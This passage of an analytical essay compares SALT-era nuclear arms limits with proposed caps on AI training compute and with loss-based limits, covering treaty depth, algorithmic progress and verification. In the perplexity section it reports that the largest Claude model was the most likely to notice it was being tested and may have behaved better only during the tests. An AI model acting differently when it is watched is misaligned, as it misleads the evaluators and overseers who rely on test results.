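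The administration argued that without the agreement the Soviet Union would add 1,000 ICBMs in five years and have more than 90 modern missile submarines. Van Cleave checked these projections against the Pentagon's earlier reports. Those reports had described silo construction as coming to a stop, and their submarine figures implied 66 to 69 boats by 1977, only slightly more than the 62 the agreement allowed. Senator Jackson asked him whether officials had adjusted the estimates to defend SALT. Van Cleave said he had no way of knowing, but that the new projections were not very credible to an outsider.

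Later evidence supports him more on missiles than on submarines. Soviet designers were already concentrating on replacing missiles in existing silos, so 1,000 additional ICBMs were unlikely. But Soviet yards soon built submarines at a pace that would have produced about 84 by October 1977, well above his figure of 66 to 69.

Throw-weight was the conservatives' main concern. Once the warheads on the large Soviet missiles were accurate enough, they could destroy American missiles in their silos. The Soviet Union could then strike with part of its force and keep the rest in reserve. A president might not dare to retaliate, knowing that the Soviets could answer by destroying American cities. Schlesinger held a similar view inside the government. According to the OSD Historical Office, he believed that SALT had to correct the American disadvantage in throw-weight or stability would gradually disintegrate.

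The Soviet Union did acquire the force that these critics feared. Its 308 SS-18s carried 3,080 warheads. American planners generally assumed that an attacker needed two warheads for each silo, so destroying all 1,054 American ICBMs would have taken 2,108 of them and left 972. But the United States would still have had its submarines at sea and any bombers that had taken off in time. We cannot tell from force counts whether a president would have been afraid to use them.

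Paul Nitze, another former SALT negotiator, was the best-known advocate of this argument. He and Jan Lodal, who had worked on SALT for Kissinger, debated the importance of throw-weight in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976. Nitze also rejected Carter's view that SALT II would make it easier to get money for new weapons. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, he expected a modest treaty to reduce support for modernization and lead to worse bargains later. Moynihan predicted almost the reverse, but because the Senate never approved SALT II, neither prediction was properly tested.

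Some of the disagreement was about Soviet motives. Paul Warnke, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, refused to treat Luttwak's *Why Arms Control Has Failed* (1978) as "a serious analysis". In their exchange in *Commentary*, Luttwak answered that Warnke wanted the United States to lead by example, as if arms races were only a matter of impulse. He thought Soviet leaders were following a deliberate strategy and could benefit from American officials who believed otherwise. If Luttwak was right, American restraint would give Moscow an advantage. Scoville wanted such restraint to replace most formal bargaining, and cited Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, which came shortly before the 1963 test ban.

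The two camps also wanted opposite remedies. Van Cleave said senators should approve the Interim Agreement only with a commitment to modernize American weapons. Scoville thought such commitments could do more damage than the agreement did good. In a later conservative critique, *Overselling and Underperforming*, Trachtenberg (2021) agrees that administrations often sought Senate support for treaties by pairing them with modernization programmes, and concludes that the treaties did not reduce military spending.

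### Whether lower limits were possible

Kissinger had argued privately that Moscow would accept much lower numbers only if the United States first started a large building programme. Carter tried to get lower numbers without one, proposing in March 1977 to cut the limit on missiles with MIRVs from 1,320 to between 1,100 and 1,200, with no more than 550 on land. The Soviet government rejected the proposal at once. Moynihan reports that William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, later told the Senate that Moscow would have rejected any proposal that did not let it modernize its ICBMs.

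The rejection supports Kissinger, but the terms were lopsided. The United States already had 550 ICBMs with MIRVs and would have kept them all. The Soviet Union eventually had 818, which was 268 more than the limit would have allowed. Moscow's refusal therefore leaves open whether it would have accepted a more balanced cut.

Van Cleave's testimony to Jackson's subcommittee, published in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1973), gives another reason to doubt that 2,400 was the lowest available number. He said American agencies bargained so hard with each other that their opening proposals were already compromises. They chose positions they thought Moscow would accept and almost never began by asking for more than they expected to get. He was describing SALT I, but the American offer of October 1974 fits the pattern. Ford proposed 2,200 when the planned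 force was about 2,000, which left little room to bargain down to a number that would require American cuts.

Arms Control Wonk's *Killing the ABM Treaty* says the Interim Agreement was "purposefully porous" because opponents of arms control in both the United States and the Soviet Union had demanded it. The post calls the agreement an important first step but says it also "ratcheted up the competition".

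Supporters expected the equal totals agreed at Vladivostok in 1974 to make later cuts easier. *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, an article in *Daedalus*, conceded that the accord would bring "no substantial controls" on existing or planned weapons. But it credited the negotiators with settling several disputes that had blocked progress, including those over forward-based systems and over British and French submarines. In his speech to Congress on SALT II, Carter called the treaty indispensable for much deeper cuts in a third agreement. Van Cleave had objected to the same promise in 1972, asking why the Soviets would give up in the next round what they had refused to give up in the current one.

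### High compliance and shallow treaties

Defenders of arms control could also point out that the two governments mostly kept to the limits. Downs and colleagues explain why such compliance may be weak evidence of success. They were responding to scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that states usually comply with treaties even without the threat of punishment. These scholars concluded that most violations come from ambiguous rules or a lack of capacity, and that governments should deal with them through consultation and technical help.

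Downs and colleagues reply that governments choose which treaties to sign, and tend to choose ones they can easily keep. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, but only because it has switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. Judging a treaty therefore also requires knowing its depth, meaning how far states must depart from what they would have done without it.

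They use a model of two countries that agree to lower their tariffs. Each country gains if both keep the agreement, but gains more in the short run if it cheats while the other complies. To deter cheating, the other country must respond by raising its own tariffs for long enough. If *G* is the extra gain from cheating once, *B* is the benefit each country gets per period from the treaty, and *δ* is the value today of a benefit worth 1 next period, then a punishment lasting *T* periods works if

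*G* ≤ *B*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

As tariff cuts get deeper, *G* grows faster than *B*, so deeper treaties need longer punishments. In the paper's example, both countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and *δ* is 0.95. A 5 percent cut needs a punishment of two periods. Even a permanent punishment, through which the cheater loses 19 times *B*, can sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent. Shallow treaties therefore need little enforcement, and states that cannot enforce deep treaties will tend to avoid them.

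Downs and colleagues classify both SALT agreements as shallow. SALT II required cuts in launchers, but it allowed the number of ICBMs with MIRVs to rise by 40 percent between signing and 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Norris and Cochran count a 27 percent rise in the combined American and Soviet total from the end of 1979 to the end of 1985, so the two sides left a large part of the permitted increase unused.

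The theory's main weakness is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues allow two substitutes, the status quo and the earlier trend, but these give very different results for Vladivostok. The table uses Norris and Cochran's Soviet counts for the first and last rows and Kissinger's working estimate for the middle row.

| Baseline | Soviet missiles and bombers | Cut required by a ceiling of 2,400 |
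|---|---|---|
| Existing force, end of 1974 | 2,423 | 23 |
| American estimate of the planned force | 2,500 | 100 |
| 1972–74 growth continued to 1985 | 3,611 | 1,211 |

The first two figures are more plausible than the one based on the trend, and they support the verdict that the ceiling was shallow. Compared with the status quo, the accord was almost worthless. It was one of the deepest arms treaties of the Cold War only if compared with the trend, which is not a credible forecast. Most of the growth came from submarines, and continuing it for 11 years would have given the Soviet Union about 1,650 submarine missiles, far more than American analysts expected.

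Another objection is that a single measure of depth hides differences between the parties. The Vladivostok ceiling was more than 400 above the American plan but probably slightly below the Soviet one. Depth at signing also leaves out the value of insurance against unlikely buildups, and any effect the treaty has on later negotiations. Downs and colleagues say there is "nothing wrong" with shallow treaties in themselves, and that their benefits may even be large. They object to using states' good record of complying with shallow treaties as evidence that they will comply with deep ones.

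Complying with SALT also meant withdrawing some submarines. The United States deactivated the *Sam Rayburn*, and the Soviet Union apparently retired one old submarine for each new one. Neither would have needed to do this if the limits had matched exactly what each side wanted, but the withdrawals were small enough to be consistent with a shallow agreement.

### From SALT II to START I

The deeper cuts that Carter had promised came in 1991, in the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I). It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 of those warheads on ballistic missiles. It also cut the Soviet heavy missiles from 308 to 154. It was the first treaty to limit total warheads as well as launchers, though it counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead however many bombs it carried.

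| Agreement | Limit on missiles and bombers | American cut from existing force | Soviet or Russian cut from existing force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok, 1974 | 2,400 | 0 | 23 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,250 | 33 | 254 |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 | 646 | 900 |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed | 182 | 0 |

The START I row uses the forces the two governments declared in September 1990 (2,246 American and 2,500 Soviet), and the New START row uses their declarations of February 2011. The counting rules changed between treaties, so the rows show only roughly how demanding each limit was.

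START I kept much of SALT's structure. It again set equal ceilings for both sides and used the same minimum range of 5,500 kilometres to define an ICBM. It also assigned each type of missile a standard number of warheads, a method that grew out of SALT II's type rules. The START negotiators used SALT's results directly, where otherwise they would have had to settle the definitions first. This is good evidence for the "first step" argument.

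The size of the cuts is harder to credit to SALT. The Soviet Union had 2,548 missiles and bombers at the end of 1979 and 2,467 at the end of 1989, so SALT II had produced a reduction of only 81 in ten years. The START talks began in 1982 and stopped in December 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986, five months after Reagan had abandoned the SALT II limits, the two leaders agreed in principle on limits of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. The change of leadership in Moscow therefore fits the timing much better than the ceilings of the 1970s do.

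Reagan had also been carrying out the kind of American weapons buildup that Kissinger thought necessary. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, accepts in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that "sometimes the weapons have to be built before they can be reduced", though she makes this general point only in passing. The buildup may have made Gorbachev more willing to bargain, but it had not persuaded his predecessors, who walked out of the talks while it was under way.

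The end of the Cold War is also only a partial explanation, since the two leaders agreed on the main numbers three years before the Berlin Wall fell. It helps explain why both governments carried out START I and then went further. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after the signing, and the treaty did not enter into force until December 1994. By December 2001, the deadline for the cuts, the United States had about 1,240 missiles and bombers and Russia about 1,140. Both totals were far below the treaty's ceiling of 1,600, so that ceiling no longer limited either country.

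The limit on warheads probably mattered more, at least to the United States, which had about 5,950 warheads under the treaty's counting rules in December 2001, only about 50 below the ceiling. Russia had about 5,520. The same treaty could therefore set a limit close to a government's actual force in one unit and hundreds above it in another.

Downs and colleagues accepted that START I, which cut vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent, was deeper than SALT. But they doubted that anyone could say how deep it was, because that depended on what the Soviet Union would have built without the treaty, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. They added that nobody would measure NATO's effect on Germany by comparing the country's behaviour before and after 1945. Their doubt applies better to the treaty's effects after 1991 than to the bargain at Reykjavik, which Gorbachev made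 while the Soviet Union was still a superpower with about 2,500 missiles and bombers.

Some reductions did not need a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older Minuteman missiles off alert and announced the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. This was close to the reciprocal restraint that Scoville had recommended in 1977, though it came only after relations had improved. Cameron, a historian of SALT, likewise argues that arms control works best as part of a wider political accommodation.

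The best-supported conclusion is that better relations and the weak Soviet, and later Russian, economy explain most of the size of the reductions, and that SALT made them easier to write into a treaty. The 1974 ceilings did not prevent deeper cuts, though some critics had feared they would. But START I came 17 years after Vladivostok, and both sides were adding warheads for most of that time.

### New START and its expiry

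After START I, the two governments again made agreements that closely followed their plans. In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 whether or not Russia signed a treaty. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 adopted the same range, which was far below the existing American force but required no cuts beyond those already planned. Arsenals can therefore shrink under a treaty that does little to cause the reductions.

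New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers, deployed or not. Some analysts said before the treaty took effect that its limits mostly followed forces the two governments already planned. The first official declarations, for February 2011, supported this view for Russia's deployed forces, which had 521 missiles and bombers and 1,537 warheads, already below both limits. The United States had 882 and 1,800, so it had to remove 182 missiles and bombers and 250 warheads from deployment.

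New START also provided for inspections and regular data exchanges, which a comparison of ceilings with planned forces leaves out. Even a limit that requires no cuts can make a rival's forces more predictable. Under New START, inspectors could also check warheads on individual missiles, which the SALT negotiators could not do. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, ending the regular data exchanges, but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

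In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal extension, and President Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. No ratified treaty has replaced it, so neither country has a binding limit on its long-range nuclear forces. There were also no binding limits on these forces from October 1977, when the Interim Agreement expired, until START I took effect in December 1994. Political promises were the only limits during that period, and for its last eight years there were no promises to observe SALT II.

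New START's expiry may eventually show how much the treaty was restraining the two sides. Either could add warheads to existing missiles much faster than it could build new missiles, so warhead numbers would probably rise first. If neither side adds many, the limits may have been close to what both wanted anyway, though each might also be holding back for fear of provoking the other.

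## AI training limits set above planned runs

Developers train an AI model by running a very large number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips. Researchers call the total the model's training compute and measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Several proposed treaties would limit training compute for much the same reason that SALT limited launchers. Chips are expensive physical objects, so inspectors have a better chance of counting them than of measuring what a model can do. But if governments set the limit above the runs that developers already plan, critics could object, as they did to SALT, that it doesn't restrain those plans.

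### Caps and reporting thresholds

Most FLOP figures in law are not caps. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP to identify the models whose developers must meet extra safety requirements, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Developers that cross this threshold can continue training. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks the threshold may be too high to cover some powerful models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged legislators to lower it to 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

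A cap prohibits larger runs altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found specific numbers in four, three of which clearly include a cap. One of the three is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

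| Proposal | Licence or monitoring required above | Training prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten also list a cap of 10²⁵ for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). That paper mentions 10²⁵ only as an example of a ceiling that would "trigger higher scrutiny" when a developer crossed it, which describes a threshold for review rather than a cap. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the later one may reflect the intended meaning.

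Miotti and Aguirre would also limit how fast a group of chips can run, and in Miotti's proposal this limit may matter more than the cap. Aguirre's limit is 10²⁰ operations a second, which would let a developer reach 10²⁷ operations in about four months. Miotti's is 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the same run would take more than three years, and a developer could reach only about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in one year.

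### What developers have run and plan to run

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret. On 4 December 2026, McCandlish and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used far less. Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research.

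The disclosure covers "most" models, so the largest may have used more. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 used about 3 × 10²⁶. He guessed that Anthropic's next big run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's guesses, and he had previously expected 6 × 10²⁷ for the next run, though in a less precise number format that chips process faster.

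Training runs grow by multiplication, so dividing the cap by the planned run makes more sense than subtracting the planned run from the cap.

| Training run | FLOP | Against a cap of 10²⁴ | Against a cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Scher and colleagues' figure) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 times over | 250 times under |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Up to 100 times over | More than 10 times under |
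| Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 300 times over | 3 times under |
| Anthropic's postponed run (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1,500 times over | 1.5 times over |

Unlike the SALT ceilings, the cap of 10²⁴ has no slack. It would prohibit new runs of a size that developers passed some time ago, although people could keep using existing models.

The cap of 10²⁷ is harder to judge. It is far above most of what Anthropic trained in 2026, but if Nesov is right about the next run, Anthropic would have to shrink that run by a third. If the run is 5 × 10²⁶, the cap would not affect it. American officials had the same difficulty in 1974, when their assessment of the ceiling's effect depended on which estimate of Soviet plans they used.

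### A worked example

Suppose the largest planned run is 10²⁶ FLOP, the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP, and planned compute grows fourfold a year. The largest run will reach the cap after about 1.7 years. Meanwhile, better algorithms will let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that gain at about sixfold a year. Over 1.7 years, developers gain a factor of 10 from more operations and almost 20 from better algorithms, so effective compute, which combines the two, grows about 200-fold. After that, it continues to grow sixfold a year from better algorithms alone, without anyone breaking the limit.

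In general, if *C* is the cap, *P* the largest planned run, *g* the yearly growth in planned compute and *a* the yearly gain from algorithms, the cap starts to limit training after

*t* = ln(*C*/*P*) ÷ ln *g* years,

and effective compute has by then grown by a factor of (*C*/*P*) × *a*ᵗ.

The fourfold growth rate is an assumption. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in 14 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. That long-run average was published in 2024, and growth may have slowed since. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model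 designs. If the gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

| Growth in planned compute | Gain from algorithms | Years until the cap limits anything | Growth in effective compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 6 times a year | 1.7 | 196 times |
| 4.5 times a year | 6 times a year | 1.5 | 154 times |
| 4.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 1.5 | 53 times |
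| 4.5 times a year | 1.9 times a year | 1.5 | 27 times |
| 2 times a year | 6 times a year | 3.3 | About 3,800 times |

Slower growth in compute makes the cap weaker, as the last row shows. If developers need only twice as many operations each year, they take longer to reach the cap, and their algorithms have more time to improve before then. In the case Kaplan describes, where a developer stays at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations, a cap of 10²⁷ would never limit that developer.

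Removing the slack would not stop effective compute from growing. With a cap of 10²⁶, equal to the largest planned run, it would still grow about 15-fold in a year and a half if algorithms improved sixfold a year. In the second row of the table, the slack accounts for a factor of 10 and algorithms for a factor of 15.

### Algorithmic progress compared with MIRVs

SALT limited launchers but let each side put more warheads on them. A compute cap would similarly limit training operations but let developers get more capability from each one. Warheads per launcher were already increasing before SALT, and algorithms are already improving without a cap, so limits did not start either trend. A cap could still speed up algorithmic progress by leaving developers no other way to get ahead.

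Algorithms improve far faster than missiles did. Between 1972 and 1985, the average number of warheads per missile or bomber rose about 10 percent a year for the Soviet Union and about 4 percent for the United States. The Soviet average slightly more than tripled in those 13 years. Algorithms, improving sixfold a year, make the same gain in about eight months.

A government also had to build new missiles with MIRVs, test them in flight and install them one silo at a time, and its rival could observe much of this. A developer with a better algorithm can use it immediately on chips it already owns. If the idea leaks or someone publishes it, other developers can use it too.

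Throw-weight limited how many useful warheads a missile could carry. The nearest equivalent in AI is that some algorithms work well only in large training runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10 percent in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If many techniques are like this, part of the measured sixfold gain came from applying them in ever larger runs, and a cap would slow that part. Patel and Han's lower figure, measured in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, is consistent with this. But they left out the companies' secret methods and all training after the first stage, which could explain the gap just as well. Davidson thinks the effect is small, given how often companies probably measure their progress.

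### The dispute over perplexity

One way to deal with algorithmic progress is to limit a measure that reflects it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about each next piece of text as someone guessing a coin toss. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means a better model. A more efficient training method lowers the loss for the same number of operations.

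Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits" that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He did not say where the first limit should be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had reached 0.732, an improvement of 0.029. Another improvement of that size would bring OpenAI to 0.703, leaving very little room before a limit of 0.70.

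In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's losses. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

First, developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. This measurement misses the later stage of reinforcement learning, when the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

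| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion before Kaplan's article came out. He noted that the loss of OpenAI's models had barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all their progress had come from later training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best capability scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning.

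Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing the last part of pretraining in a way that raises the loss but does not harm the finished product. Customers care about a model's capabilities, not its loss, so a company that made its capability scores look worse would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Third, Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. This is the same kind of substitution as putting more warheads on a fixed number of launchers. As evidence, which he called preliminary, he published misbehaviour scores for four recent Claude models, which fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. The largest model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested, so it may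 have behaved better only during the tests.

Another problem is that a common limit on loss would constrain Anthropic before OpenAI, even if their models were about equally capable. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, which lowers the loss. Claude Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but their capability scores were almost the same, at 179.4 and 176.4. Developers could avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but someone would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

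Both companies have commercial interests in the outcome, but OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan's first objection, so accepting it does not require trusting Anthropic. Loss would be a useful second limit alongside compute but a poor replacement for it. Kaplan instead proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of the finished model's capabilities and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

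### What SALT suggests about designing a cap

Governments would need to know what developers plan before they could tell whether a training cap limits anything. After Vladivostok, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt made the MIRV ceiling look like a cut by comparing it with a larger American programme. A developer would have the same reason to exaggerate its plans, since a larger declared plan makes a generous cap look strict. Chip orders and electricity contracts are harder to inflate than stated plans.

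The baseline should also be measured as of a date that has already passed. An AI agreement that exempted training runs already under way would reward developers for starting them early, as SALT I rewarded the Soviet Union for starting silos during the talks.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing how developers divide their compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee it. These figures could become part of a baseline, but they describe current activity, so developers would have to add their planned runs.

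SALT II would have lowered the overall ceiling by only about 6 percent. A compute cap would need a schedule of much larger reductions, because it would have to fall as fast as algorithms improve to keep effective compute from rising. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would need to drop to 1.7 × 10²⁶ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁵ after two and 4.6 × 10²⁴ after three.

Governments could not continue this for long, because smaller runs need fewer chips. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If developers achieve 40 percent of that in practice, the largest permitted run would take roughly this long:

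| Size of run | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, but it has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to monitor every group of more than 16 H100s. At the same speed per chip, the smallest such group, with 17 H100s, would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

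Someone also has to decide on each reduction. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Miotti and Wasil proposed that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model matches earlier test results with less compute. A cap that fell automatically unless governments agreed to stop the reduction would be stronger than either, because a deadlock would then lower the cap instead of leaving it unchanged.

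Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable, to limit gains that the cap does not count. SALT II's limit on warheads per missile had a similar purpose. Scher and colleagues believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs used only approved methods. But establishing that no one has found a way to make models more capable is much harder than counting the warheads released in a missile test, and the ban would restrict ordinary scientific work.

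In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but supports a narrower rule, with speed limits to stop AI from taking over the whole process of building its successors. This rule would address one of the main reasons to expect algorithms to improve even faster, but evaluators would need access to a company's internal research to enforce it.

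Ford treated the Vladivostok ceiling as a level to maintain. An AI agreement could rule out treating its cap this way by stating that no developer has a right or a duty to train up to the cap, and that no agency may cite it as a reason to fund a larger run. A licence requirement would do more. Under the proposals by Miotti and Aguirre, a developer would need permission for any run between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, so a run below the cap would not automatically be legal.

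This is probably the least urgent of the four measures, since the United States never built up to its ceiling. A more likely problem is that developers will protect options they don't currently plan to use, as the governments did in SALT.

### The case for a loose first cap

To enforce even a cap of 10²⁷, governments would have to know where the large groups of chips are, require developers to declare big runs and send inspectors to check. They would also have to agree on how to count compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that experts disagree about whether to include training after the first stage and the compute used to run a finished model. A cap that barely restricted developers would be easier to agree on. Once governments had settled how to count and verify, they could lower the cap without starting again, much as the START negotiators reused SALT's definitions.

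A loose cap could also create a habit of compliance, as when the Soviet navy apparently kept to its submarine limit after the limit had expired. It would also offer the insurance that defenders claimed for SALT. A government that feared a rival's run of 10²⁸ would have less reason to prepare its own.

Scher and colleagues also support gradual progress, although they want a much lower cap in the end. Their plan begins with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions as political support grows.

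However, governments can require reports and inspections without a cap, so these benefits do not by themselves justify one. The stronger reason to include a cap is that it gives inspectors a prohibition to enforce and later negotiators a number to lower. The cap would also have to be lowered much sooner than the SALT ceilings were. START I came 17 years after Vladivostok, but if effective compute under a fixed cap grows sixfold a year, it will grow 36-fold in two years.

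Some critics think even the current voluntary measures show the danger of settling for too little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably a deal with China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's decision to postpone its next big run by at least six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate rests on a model, but it shows how little a change in the activity a limit counts can affect the outcome people care about.

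### Where the comparison with SALT fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and changes quickly and unpredictably, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful where the two cases differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

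The American and Soviet governments owned the weapons they limited and could order their armed forces to comply. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to control competing private companies that may have data centres in several countries. These companies could press for a higher cap, as the armed services did, but they would also have customers and investors to satisfy.

Planned training runs are also harder to discover than planned missile forces. American officials did not know what Moscow intended, but they could watch new silos appear over several years. A developer can change the size of a run shortly before starting it. Even evaluators with unusual access can tell the public only part of what they learn. When METR, a non-profit, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to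 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check most of the evidence for them.

At Vladivostok the two sides had forces of similar size, which made equal ceilings possible. AI developers are not so evenly matched. Under an equal cap, a developer far below it could keep growing while the leader had to stop, so the leader would lose its advantage in compute. But equal compute would not produce equal capabilities. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, a cap would leave Anthropic with the better models until the others caught up in algorithms. Governments would have to decide whether they wanted equal compute or equal capabilities. SALT's negotiators found it hard to agree on what kind of equality they wanted,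 even though they could count missiles.

Finally, a satellite image of a data centre can't show whether it is training a model, because the same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the building, which SALT never required, or reliable monitoring equipment on the chips.

Hidden sites are a further problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips but located the data centres for only 15 percent of them. They conclude that no one can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owners are trying to conceal them. A site with 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ in about a month, but would need most of a year for 10²⁷. A loose cap is easier to enforce than a strict one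 because violating it takes more chips and more time. SALT's verifiers faced less of this trade-off, since a silo was about as visible under a ceiling of 1,800 as under one of 2,400.
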